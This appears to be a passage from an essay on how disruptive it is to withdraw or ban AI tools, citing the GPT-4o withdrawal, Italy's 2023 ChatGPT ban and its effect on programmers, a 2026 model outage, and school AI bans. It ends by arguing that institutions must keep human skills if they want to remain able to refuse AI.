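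The protesters also wanted to keep using AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some built their own versions of the model. Developers could still pay to use the basic model, but fans considered it worse than the more talkative version that OpenAI was also withdrawing. If the model had been open-weight, they could have kept the exact version they wanted.

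**Italy's ChatGPT ban** gives some evidence of how disruptive it is to remove a widely used product. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian users of GitHub, a website for sharing code, with users elsewhere in Europe. Their first study found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose.

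Their later study, with a larger sample, found a more mixed effect. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The disruption was short or uncertain, but programmers relied on AI much less in 2023 than they do now. Even today, losing one model may be manageable. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for almost 19 days in June 2026, its customers could use other models. Neither case shows what would happen if every advanced model became unavailable at once.

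**School bans** are an attempt to refuse the technology itself, at least in one setting. In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported that month in "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?" New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These decisions fit Jedlička's expectation that the spread of AI will provoke resistance.

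Schools can refuse AI more easily than most institutions. They control what happens in the classroom, they do not lose customers to competitors that use AI, and their teachers still know how to teach without it. A software company that has replaced half its programmers with AI has none of these advantages. Schools still cannot stop students from using chatbots at home, and parents may turn against a ban if employers and universities expect experience with AI. An institution that wants to remain able to refuse AI has to keep enough people who can do the work without it, and pay them even in years when the AI works well.
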